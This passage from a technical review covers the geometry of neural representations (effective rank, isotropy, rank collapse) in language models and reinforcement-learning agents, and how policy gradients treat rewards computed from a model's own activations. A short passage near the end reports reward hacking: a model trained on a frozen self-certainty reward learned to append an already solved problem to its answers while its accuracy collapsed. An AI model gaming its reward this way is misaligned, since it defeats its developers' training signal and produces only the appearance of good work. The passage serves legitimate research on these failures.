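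Language models meet both conditions. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In the toy model, a linear network trained with cross-entropy, these conditions are enough to produce the changes in rank. Transformers also have attention, nonlinear layers and skip connections, any of which could contribute to the changes.

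### High variance and usefulness

The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most important for a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on SciQ after either removing the highest-variance directions from the representations or keeping only those directions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
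|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Keeping only the top ten directions reduced accuracy to chance or below, whereas removing them made almost no difference. According to Shravan, a 2018 study by Mu and Viswanath found that the leading directions in older word vectors mostly encoded word frequency, and that removing them improved results on later tasks. Frequency may also matter little on SciQ, where the model only has to rank four answers, so removing the top directions could do more damage when a model writes text.

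Li and colleagues take the result as support for measures that use the full spectrum, such as effective rank. The result does rule out judging a model by its top directions alone, but effective rank weights directions by variance, so removing directions that do not affect accuracy can change it greatly. A spectrum of 2,048 eigenvalues with α = 1 has an effective rank of about 281, which rises to about 774 without the ten largest eigenvalues. If Pythia-1B had this spectrum, the ablation would have nearly tripled its effective rank while changing its accuracy by about one percentage point.

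### Fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank through the three stages of this further training in Tülu 3.1 8B, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to instructions | Rises |
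| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | Rises |
| RLVR | Rewards for answers that a program has checked | Falls |

The change was steady within each stage. The measurements used web texts as input, so the lower rank after RLVR reflects a change in how the network represented the same texts, not just less varied responses.

For DPO, Li and colleagues point to a similarity with contrastive learning. Let r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability of response y under the model, π₀(y) is its probability under a reference model and β is a constant. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

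−log [ exp(r(y⁺)) / (exp(r(y⁺)) + exp(r(y⁻))) ].

The DPO loss has the form of a contrastive loss with one negative example, but this similarity alone does not explain why the rank rose. InfoNCE compares distances between representations, while DPO compares probabilities of responses and so does not directly push representations apart. Contrastive training can also reduce the number of dimensions in use, as it did in SimCLR.

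Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning reflects the model memorizing training examples and becoming less robust. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on that dataset, but their loss on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm, leveled off or rose slightly. They also had a language model judge these models against versions fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. The share of comparisons won by the models fine-tuned on the Anthropic dataset fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining got longer.

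Later checkpoints were more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, and the effective rank of the base model rose over the same checkpoints. The experiment does not show that the higher rank caused the greater sensitivity, because longer pretraining also changes much else in a model.

For RLVR, Li and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, on problems from AMC-23, a mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than the DPO model at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. Some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than the final model at pass@256.

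Both results are possible if training makes some correct answers more likely and others less likely. Suppose a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@16 is 35% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first rate to 50% and lowers the second to zero, both averages become 50%. The model then does better with 16 attempts but worse with 256, because additional attempts no longer help with the second problem.

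Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. The lower rank and the lower pass@256 could also be separate effects of the same training. They studied only one complete pipeline, in which RLVR came last, so they could not separate the effect of RLVR from that of its position. Rank changed differently in the measurements behind VERL, a method that uses effective rank in reinforcement learning.

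### Weight spectra and activation spectra

A model's weights behave differently from its activations during these stages. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared weight matrices before and after 29 steps of post-training in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The singular values hardly changed. The average cosine between each matrix's vector of singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case.

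That cosine depends mostly on the largest singular values, so Qi and colleagues also recorded the greatest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value. In 12 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and a later stage of its training, this change averaged less than 0.04%. Supervised fine-tuning produced larger changes, up to 8.6%.

One of their models, OLMo-2 7B, went through the same three kinds of training as Tülu.

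| Stage | Size of the weight update | Greatest change in a singular value | Average stable rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 140.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.3% | 0.62% | 140.6 |
| DPO, compared with the fine-tuned model | 0.2% | 0.02% | 140.5 |
| RLVR, compared with the fine-tuned model | 0.2% | 0.03% | 140.5 |

Training can change a weight matrix's input and output directions without changing its singular values. In the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are the input directions and the columns of U are the output directions. The matrix multiplies the input's component along each column of V by a singular value and outputs the result along the corresponding column of U.

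The spectrum of the activations depends on those directions. If the inputs to a linear layer with weight matrix W have covariance C, its outputs have covariance WCWᵀ. Suppose the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, and W has singular values of 2 and 1. If the larger singular value scales the direction with more variance, the output variances are 16 and 1 and the effective rank is 1.25. If the same singular values are swapped between the two directions, both output variances are 4 and the effective rank is 2.

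Training rarely causes such large rotations, but small ones can matter when the input spectrum is steep. For example, if a route reads a direction with variance 1, turning it by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) toward a direction with variance 10,000 doubles the variance of its output. Changes in one layer also alter the inputs to the next, so their effects can accumulate with depth.

Qi and colleagues tested whether the changes in the multipliers affect performance. They expressed each update in terms of the base model's routes and removed the part that rescaled existing routes. In 25 cases, post-training had raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by at least one point. In 24 of these, the model without the rescaling part scored within 4.3 points of the full model.

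The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It lost 20.3 points and often kept changing its approach without giving a final answer. In most other cases, the removed part was a tiny fraction of the update, so removing it could hardly have done much harm. An 8-billion-parameter model is a better test, because rescaling made up 15% of its update by squared size. Removing that part lowered its score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it by 15.2.

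These results are compatible with the rank changes that Li and colleagues found in activations. They do not confirm the explanation, because neither group measured the spectra of both weights and activations in the same models. A developer who checks only the singular values of the weights could miss a large change in the representations that probes and monitors use.

### Rank and accuracy over time

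Li and colleagues compared pretraining checkpoints within each of six language models and found that checkpoints with lower effective rank tended to have higher accuracy on SciQ. The correlations between effective rank and accuracy ranged from −0.62 to −0.89 across the models. Accuracy also correlated with α, which rises as the spectrum gets steeper, at between 0.54 and 0.84. By contrast, Garrido and colleagues had found that higher rank generally accompanied higher accuracy among image encoders trained with a single method.

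Garrido and colleagues compared separately trained models, while Li and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of one model. Accuracy on SciQ rises through most of pretraining, so it correlates with anything else that trends over the same period. The sign of the correlation can also depend on which checkpoints are chosen, since accuracy improved both while the rank was rising and while it was falling. The reported p-values are very small, but successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations.

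Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Their controls on the toy model were interventions, but in the language models they did not change the spectrum during training while holding the data and the rest of the loss fixed. Their observations therefore do not establish whether raising the rank would help a language model. If anything, the correlations on SciQ suggest that lowering it would help.

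## Experiments with geometric penalties

Researchers can test the effect of geometry more directly by adding a loss term that changes it and comparing the result with ordinary training. In self-supervised vision, such a term is often part of the main objective because the network can collapse without it. Language models and reinforcement-learning agents usually train successfully without one, which makes the comparison possible.

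### The cosine penalty

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a remedy for the narrow cone of token vectors. They added the average cosine between vectors in the vocabulary table to the usual loss L₀:

L = L₀ + (γ/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŵᵢ·ŵⱼ,

where N is the size of the vocabulary, ŵᵢ is token i's vector scaled to length 1, and γ, the weight of the penalty, was 1 in the experiments. They tested it on a recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia text and on transformers that translate between English and German. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. BLEU measures the overlap with reference translations, so higher is better.

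| Model | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | Perplexity | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Recurrent model, fine-tuned | Perplexity | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Recurrent model with a cache of recent words | Perplexity | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Base transformer, English to German | BLEU | 27.30 | 28.38 |
| Large transformer, English to German | BLEU | 28.40 | 28.94 |
| Base transformer, German to English | BLEU | 31.00 | 31.93 |

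All six results improved, although the paper gives a single figure for each and no spread over repeated runs.

It is less clear that a better spectrum caused the improvement. The penalty does not act directly on the centered spectrum, because the average cosine of unit vectors depends only on their mean. If half the vectors in a table equal v and the other half equal −v, the penalty is at its minimum, but the vectors span only one dimension. Gao and colleagues found that the singular values of their table became more even, but they divided each set by its largest value before comparing them. If the largest singular value came mainly from the mean, shrinking the mean would raise all the others on this scale without changing the centered spectrum.

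Later methods adjusted the spectrum or addressed the cause of the cone. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* guides the singular values of the output table toward a slowly decaying distribution. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training alone reduced degeneration across the whole table. It proposes limiting one part of the gradient on rare tokens, because a penalty on every token also disturbs frequent tokens whose vectors are already good.

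*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes repetitive text to anisotropic token representations and reports better text after contrastive training. It also introduces a new decoding method, so an improvement from the two together does not show that isotropy was responsible.

### I-STAR

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) introduces I-STAR, which adds the penalty λ(1 − IsoScore*) to the loss. IsoScore* is 1 when all eigenvalues are equal and 0 when only one is nonzero, so a positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative λ discourages it.

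The published procedure scales the eigenvalues, measures their distance from a vector of ones and rescales the result twice. These steps simplify to

IsoScore* = (PR − 1) / (d − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio and d is the number of dimensions. The spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1) has a participation ratio of 2.91 and so a score of 0.64.

Sampling noise makes this score too low in small batches. For 700 samples from an isotropic Gaussian in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.48 instead of 1. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore average each batch's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 token representations. They update this second matrix after every pass over the data. On one task, leaving out this correction lowered the performance of three models by 0.8% to 6.2%.

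They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks that included judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases and answering questions. For each model and task, they tried λ = −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 and computed the penalty from the token representations of all layers together. The table shows the average of the nine task scores, each averaged over five runs. In these experiments, the cosine penalty acts on the last layer's representations instead of the vocabulary table.

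| Model | No penalty | I-STAR with the best λ | Cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 79.98 | 80.48 | 78.65 |
| BERT | 78.16 | 78.47 | 77.72 |
| DistilBERT | 75.16 | 75.41 | 74.85 |

The best λ was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task. With that value, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 combinations, tied in one and did worse in five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and some of it could come from choosing the best of many settings, an advantage ordinary fine-tuning did not have. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because the search included as many positive values as negative ones. Performance also tended to fall as isotropy rose, although ALBERT showed no clear trend on two tasks.

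### Why the results contradict earlier claims

Rudman and Eickhoff attribute the disagreement with earlier work mainly to faulty measures. One is the average cosine similarity, which can be high when the mean is far from the origin, even if the spectrum is flat. Another common measure, the partition score, compares sums of exponentials along different directions. It also depends on the mean, and rotating the data can change it.

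Their test of the cosine penalty supports this criticism. The penalty shifted the mean of the activations, mostly in one coordinate, but the last layers still had IsoScore* values of 0.004 to 0.007 after fine-tuning on a sentiment task. In 768 dimensions, these values correspond to participation ratios of about 4 to 6.

The effect of a geometric penalty also depends on the type of task. Classification is easier when the classes form separate clusters, but separating them makes the spectrum less even. Suppose two equally common classes in ten dimensions have variance 1 in every direction, and their means lie at −1 and 1 on the first axis. The overall spectrum is (2, 1, …, 1), the participation ratio is 9.3, and the best linear classifier is right 84% of the time. If the means move to −3 and 3, the first eigenvalue becomes 10, the participation ratio falls to 3.3, and accuracy rises to 99.9%.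 A penalty that favors isotropy would discourage this separation.

The results of Gao and colleagues therefore do not necessarily conflict with those of Rudman and Eickhoff. Gao and colleagues trained models to generate text and changed the vocabulary table, whereas Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned existing models, mostly as classifiers, and changed their internal representations. Their method, I-STAR, mainly affected the early layers, and later layers stayed highly anisotropic even with a positive λ. Rudman and Eickhoff also caution that fine-tuning requires models to change in few steps, so isotropy might have a different effect if encouraged throughout pretraining.

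### Penalties in larger language models

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* tests both penalties in continued pretraining, where a model trains further on new text with its original objective. The researchers adapted nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to ten African languages. They applied each penalty to the final layer and measured performance on natural language inference, multiple-choice knowledge questions and mathematics problems.

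Each penalty changed the property it targeted and had little effect on the other. The cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.18 to 0.69 relative to the original models. I-STAR raised the isotropy score by 0.001 to 0.029. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the increase was 0.027, equivalent to about 110 more dimensions by participation ratio.

The penalties hardly changed performance. Compared with continued pretraining without a penalty, the average score changed by −0.2 to +0.4 points with the cosine penalty and by −0.2 to +0.1 with I-STAR. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.2 points despite its extra dimensions. With the cosine penalty, the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, improved from 15.6% to 16.5% on mathematics problems presented without worked examples, but its average rose by only 0.1 points.

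The paper concludes that separating individual tokens matters more than using the whole space evenly, but differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence for this. Many of the smaller models also scored close to chance on the inference and knowledge questions, so these tests could not have detected a modest improvement. In preliminary tuning, negative values of λ did not help either, although they had in the BERT experiments.

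### Joint-embedding losses

Some recent work applies the agreement term from self-supervised vision to language models. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes LLM-JEPA, which treats a text description and the matching code as two views of the same content. It reports significant gains over ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models in writing regular expressions and database queries and in solving school mathematics problems.

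LLM-JEPA needs naturally paired data. A later method, *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026), was introduced to remove this requirement, according to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026). In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) address a different problem, that strongly aligned views do not guarantee accurate or stable predictions. They store training pairs in a memory and retrieve relevant ones at each step for additional supervision. Their method outperformed LLM-JEPA on four datasets, including one of open-ended factual questions.

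These gains provide little evidence about whether a flatter spectrum helps. A joint-embedding loss gives the model information about which texts and programs have the same meaning, which a purely spectral penalty does not. That information could improve performance even if the rank stayed the same or fell.

### Feature rank in value-based agents

Researchers found a more severe loss of dimensions in deep reinforcement learning. A value-based agent, such as the game-playing DQN, uses a network to predict the total future reward of each action. The network is trained to match the immediate reward plus its own earlier prediction for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. The agent's features are the activations of the last layer before the output.

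In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues reported that the rank of these features drops steeply after an initial period of learning. They measured rank by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all singular values. They call this count the effective rank, but it differs from Roy and Vetterli's entropy-based measure of the same name. In agents trained on fixed datasets of Atari games, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained active, and performance generally fell with the rank.

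To isolate the cause, they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards recorded in the data, and the rank no longer collapsed. Starting each round of fitting with a fresh network did not prevent the collapse. Their theory explains how repeated rounds can favor large directions. In a simplified model, k rounds multiply a direction by 1 + s + … + s^(k−1), where s depends on the environment and on how strongly each fit smooths the predictions. For directions with s = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the multipliers both start at 1 but approach 10 and 2, respectively, as the rounds continue.

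Kumar and colleagues then added the penalty σ_max² − σ_min², which shrinks the largest singular value and enlarges the smallest. They tested it on fixed datasets and on agents that collect new data as they learn.

| Agent | Training data | Median change in performance | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Fixed | +74.5% | 16 of 16 |
| CQL, designed for fixed datasets | Fixed | +14.1% | 11 of 16 |
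| Rainbow, an improved DQN | New data | +20.6% | – |
| DQN | New data | −11.5% | – |

The penalty helped most in the setting most vulnerable to collapse, but it lowered performance in another. The penalty also depends on the scale of the features. Halving all the features reduces the penalty to a quarter of its value without changing their rank, so part of the gain could come from smaller features. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

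### Preserving the ability to learn

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well agents could still learn at different points in training. They saved copies of the agents at each point and trained each copy to reproduce the outputs of a random network. In most of the Atari games tested, copies saved later did modestly worse after the same amount of training on this new task.

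Lyle and colleagues also measured feature rank by counting singular values above a fixed threshold. Unlike a scale-free measure, this count falls when all features shrink toward zero. Rank declined consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Among difficult games, agents with low feature rank scored less than half as much as people, while agents with high rank tended to do better. The researchers concluded that sufficient rank appears necessary for progress but does not guarantee it.

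Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), doesn't maximize rank. It adds ten linear outputs gᵢ to the features and penalizes

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))²,

where θ are the current weights, θ₀ are the initial weights and β = 100. The network must therefore preserve and amplify some of the distinctions between states that it made before training.

InFeR tended to raise feature rank and improved Rainbow's results overall across 57 Atari games. Most of the gains came in games where Rainbow scored well below humans. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a DQN variant that earned no reward without InFeR overtook standard Rainbow late in training when InFeR was added. But InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including *Asteroids* and *Jamesbond*.

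Two further experiments help explain this. Lyle and colleagues gave Rainbow's final layer a set of fixed random features, which should have helped if the agent only needed more feature directions. Performance did not improve. They then doubled the width of the feature layer in games where InFeR had hurt performance, and the harm shrank, disappeared or turned into a benefit. The regularizer seems to work by changing how the whole network learns, and its constraints hurt performance when the network is too narrow.

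### When rank stops predicting performance

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested under more conditions whether rank predicts performance. They trained agents on fixed datasets and measured rank with the same count as Kumar and colleagues. With one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, higher rank was associated with better performance on Atari games. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

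The activation function accounted for much of the difference. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input is "dead" and adds nothing to the rank. Agents with many dead units had low rank and performed poorly. Networks that used tanh, a smooth function, did not lose rank in this way.

Gulcehre and colleagues compared 256 configurations of DQN on two games by splitting them into higher-rank and lower-rank groups. With a median split in *Gravitar*, the higher-rank group's normalized score was higher by 1.15 with ReLU but by only 0.19 with tanh. In *Asterix*, the difference was 0.09 with ReLU and at most 0.02 in either direction with tanh at each of four thresholds. These comparisons are correlational, because training determined which group each agent belonged to.

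Gulcehre and colleagues also trained Atari agents with CURL, a contrastive loss of the kind used in vision. At a weight of about 1, it prevented the rank from collapsing but made the agents perform worse. Moderate weights changed neither rank nor performance much. The researchers suggest that the high-rank networks could no longer filter out irrelevant details of the image.

Agents trained to imitate the recorded actions are another counterexample. They had much higher rank than DQN but earned less reward, and their performance fell more when the researchers shifted or rescaled the images. With a high enough learning rate, imitation training also produced dead units and a collapse in rank, so bootstrapping is not the only cause of these problems.

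### Collapse under PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is closer to the methods used to train language models. Like GRPO, it adjusts a policy directly and clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. They defined feature rank as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the sum of squared singular values. For singular values of (20, 1, 1, 1), this gives a rank of 1, while the count used by Kumar and colleagues gives 4.

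The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games, in all four robot tasks with ReLU activations, and in three of the four with tanh. More passes over each batch of experience accelerated the decline. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks.

After a complete collapse, all the feature units were dead and the output depended only on constant terms. The agent chose among actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Someone who measured only the randomness of its actions could have mistaken this for healthy exploration.

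Clipping did not prevent the collapse. It stops an example from contributing to the gradient once its probability ratio passes the limit, but updates from other examples can still move that ratio. If two states have nearly identical features, an update for one also changes the action probabilities in the other. As the rank falls, more states affect each other in this way. Moalla and colleagues therefore penalized changes in the inputs to the feature layer's activation function, which mitigated the collapse.

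A language model can fail without ending up with lower-rank representations. The representations of Gan and colleagues' web-browsing agent had a higher rank after it failed than before training.

### The limits of raising rank

Experiments that add a geometric loss term provide stronger evidence than correlations because the researcher chooses which models are trained with the term. A difference in performance is then an effect of the term, but not necessarily of the representations' rank, because these terms also change the mean or scale of the features, or how quickly the network changes.

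The largest benefits came when agents had lost much of their ability to distinguish states or to learn new targets. An agent with identical features in every state cannot choose different actions in different states, so even a crude method of restoring some variation can help.

Raising the rank of representations has no consistent effect on models that already work. Greater isotropy made the BERT models worse and left the larger language models almost unchanged, while a strong contrastive loss raised the rank of Atari agents' representations but hurt the agents' performance. The rank alone also does not show whether a model already works. The last layers of BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT had participation ratios of only about 4 to 6 in 768 dimensions, but still supported 91% to 92% accuracy on the sentiment task.

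## What a policy gradient does with a reward computed from activations

A geometric penalty in the loss changes representations directly, because training differentiates the penalty through the network that produces them. Policy optimization normally scores finished texts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely without differentiating the score, even when the score is computed from the model's own activations. A spectral reward therefore acts directly on the model's geometry only if the training code differentiates the score.

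### Two terms in the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes text y in response to some prompt, and let R(y, θ) be a score based on the activations for that text. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y) R(y, θ).

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), each sum is an average over texts that the model writes:

∇J = E[R(y, θ) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y, θ)].

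The text term, which is the average with ∇log π, changes which texts the model produces. The activation term, which is the average with ∇R, changes the activations for a fixed text. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this two-part gradient for any loss in which the same parameters affect both the random choices and the loss for a given choice.

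The text term requires only the value of R, not its derivative, so it works even when the reward comes from a program that checks an answer. Such a reward does not depend on θ, so its activation term is zero. Standard policy-gradient code assumes a reward of this kind. It stores each score as a plain number, turns the scores into advantages and differentiates only the probabilities of the texts. If the scores come from the activations of the model being trained, the same code drops the activation term without warning.

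Adding a constant b to every score does not change the text term, because E[b ∇log π(y)] = b ∇Σ_y π(y) = b ∇1 = 0. The text term therefore depends only on differences in score between texts.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, already used in language-model training to keep the model close to a reference model, has both terms. A common estimate of it is log π(y) − log π₀(y), where π₀ is the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using this estimate. Code that adds it to the reward uses only the text term, and code that adds it to the loss uses only the derivative for a fixed text. That derivative, ∇log π(y), averages to zero, so the estimate gives the correct gradient when added to the reward and no systematic gradient when added to the loss. When Shah and colleagues added it to the loss, training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was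 unstable at three of the four penalty weights they tried. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also warns that differentiating a sampled KL estimate does not give the right gradient in general.

For a spectral score, neither term is zero in general, so code that uses only one of them can miss a real effect.

### Frozen, live and differentiable scores

| How training uses the score | Text term | Activation term |
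|---|---|---|
| Reward from a frozen scorer | Used | Zero |
| Reward from a live scorer | Used | Dropped |
| Loss differentiated through activations | Usually dropped | Used |

A frozen scorer computes the reward R(y, θ₀) from the text y using fixed parameters θ₀, so the reward's derivative with respect to θ is zero. Tang and Yang use a frozen scorer in SR-GRPO so that the model cannot raise its reward by changing its own geometry.

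A live scorer uses the current activations of the model being trained. *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VERL, which adjusts advantages using the effective rank of the model's own hidden states. If the code treats such a score as a constant, each update improves the choice of texts under the current scorer but also changes the scorer. The gradient calculation ignores this change, so the updates do not follow the full gradient of J.

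Only a loss differentiated through the activations is a direct push on geometry. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, added one to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their method, Hidden-Align, takes the correct responses to a problem and finds the last-layer representation just before each response states its answer. The extra loss is one minus the average cosine between these vectors. For a vector hᵢ with unit direction ĥᵢ, the gradient of its cosine with another vector hⱼ is

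(ĥⱼ − (ĥᵢ·ĥⱼ) ĥᵢ) / ‖hᵢ‖,

so each training step turns the vectors toward one another. This is a push toward less variation at that position, the opposite of a rank reward. With a weight of only 0.001, the loss raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks from 52.0% to 58.2%.

Wang and colleagues write that the subtracted part of the gradient prevents collapse to a single point. But the subtraction removes only the component that would change the vector's length, and the loss is still lowest when all the vectors point the same way. The small weight and the main training objective limit the collapse instead.

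### Two texts with equal scores

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 and can write only two texts. It writes text A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and text B otherwise. For either text, the squared singular values of the token matrix are 1 and θ, so the stable rank is 1 + θ.

The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for text A and −p for text B. The two terms are

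- text term: p(1 + θ)(1 − p) − (1 − p)(1 + θ)p = 0
- activation term: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1

The expected reward is 1 + θ for every p, so its true derivative with respect to θ is 1, all of which comes from the activation term. GRPO gets no gradient from this reward, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. A frozen scorer would also give both texts the same reward.

If a developer instead maximizes the stable rank by differentiating it, θ rises to 1, where the activations spread evenly over two directions. If θ starts at 0, this also raises the probability of text A from 50% to 73%, although A never scored higher than B.

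GRPO only compares texts under the same weights, but a developer can accidentally introduce a comparison between different weights by choosing checkpoints or training settings by their live stable rank. This selection favors weights that spread activations over more directions, even if the reward during training came from a frozen scorer.

### Drift without a direct push

The activations change even without the activation term, because the text term changes the weights that produce both the activations and the next-token probabilities.

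Suppose text A in the example has another squared singular value of 1. Its stable rank is then 2 + θ, while that of text B remains 1 + θ. The text term is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at θ = 0, for both a live scorer and a scorer frozen at θ = 0. Training raises θ to make text A more likely, which also widens the activations for both texts, although the reward only favored choosing A over B. If a higher θ narrowed the activations instead, a frozen scorer would produce the same update, and the trained model would have a lower stable rank.

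More generally, let g be the text term. After a small step of size η, the live score of a fixed text changes by about

η g·∇R(y, θ).

The scalar product can be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how the network uses its weights, so a large drift does not necessarily raise the score.

Live stable rank can be higher after training because the model writes different texts or because it represents the same texts differently. Researchers can separate these effects by running both the original and the trained model on texts written before and after training. If the original model gives the new texts a higher score than the old ones, the texts have changed in a way that raises the score. If the trained model gives the old texts a different score than the original model does, the representations have changed.

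Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *Features as Rewards*, using a reward based on probes instead of a spectrum. They trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own factual errors. The reward came largely from probes that read the original model's activations and predicted whether a correction or retraction had resolved the error. After training, they used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, and the success rate was almost the same whether the probes read activations from the original model or the trained one.

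The representations had therefore not drifted enough to change which attempts the probes scored highest. The comparison used one training run. Drift that lowered every score by the same amount would not have changed which attempt was chosen, because that depends only on the order of the scores.

In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) supplement the usual advantage with a score based on the current model's hidden states and attention patterns. Because the attention patterns shift as the model trains, they periodically use new responses to retrain the small network that computes the score.

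### One statistic used in all three ways

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tried the frozen, live and differentiable versions of one internal score, self-certainty. It measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over a response. Like spectral measures, it depends on both the text and the weights.

With a frozen scorer, the model learned after about 100 steps to exploit the reward by appending a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the answers' self-certainty while accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable with a live scorer in GRPO. When Zhao and colleagues differentiated self-certainty as a loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

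Zhao and colleagues conclude that a live scorer prevents exploitation, whereas Tang and Yang call a frozen one critical for the same purpose. They are addressing different kinds of exploitation. With a frozen scorer, the model cannot raise its reward through its own activations, but it can still learn to produce texts that the scorer overrates. A live scorer's ratings of those texts may change as training continues, but they will not necessarily improve.

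Later experiments show that the live version can fail too. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with live self-certainty as the only reward. Accuracy improved early and then declined in all three. In runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty increased while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

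The live score can rise in these runs even though the code drops the activation term. Reinforcing a text makes its tokens more likely, which tends to make the next-token probabilities more uneven and so raises self-certainty. In the notation above, g·∇R is probably positive for this score. The results show that dropping the activation term is not enough to prevent a model from collapsing, but they do not show what a live spectral reward would do, because there is no equally simple reason to expect reinforcement to raise stable rank.

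### Stable rank and the average cosine

Tang and Yang compute stable rank from a matrix H with one row per token, without subtracting the mean. Let the rows h₁, …, h_T have length 1, and let c̄ be the average cosine over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. If c̄ is positive, the stable rank is at most 1/c̄:

1. Σᵢ σᵢ² = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖² = T.
2. σ₁² ≥ ‖Hᵀu‖² = (1/T) Σᵢⱼ hᵢ·hⱼ = T c̄, where u is the unit vector with every entry equal to 1/√T.
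3. Stable rank = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁² ≤ T / (T c̄) = 1/c̄.

The second line holds because σ₁² is the maximum of ‖Hᵀu‖² over all unit vectors u. An average cosine of 0.5 therefore caps the stable rank at 2, regardless of the response's length or the layer's width. Ethayarajh found an average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in GPT-2's middle layers. If the tokens of a response had the same average, the cap would be about 1.67.

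The bound can keep the stable rank low even when the tokens vary in many directions. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the cosine between any two different tokens is 0.5. Then c̄ is 0.505 and the stable rank is 1.98, exactly at the bound. After subtracting the mean, the vectors spread evenly over 99 directions and have a stable rank of 99. The uncentered score is low only because the tokens share a component.

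A low average cosine does not guarantee a high stable rank, because vectors split evenly between v and −v still span only one dimension.

For vectors of any length, the same proof gives

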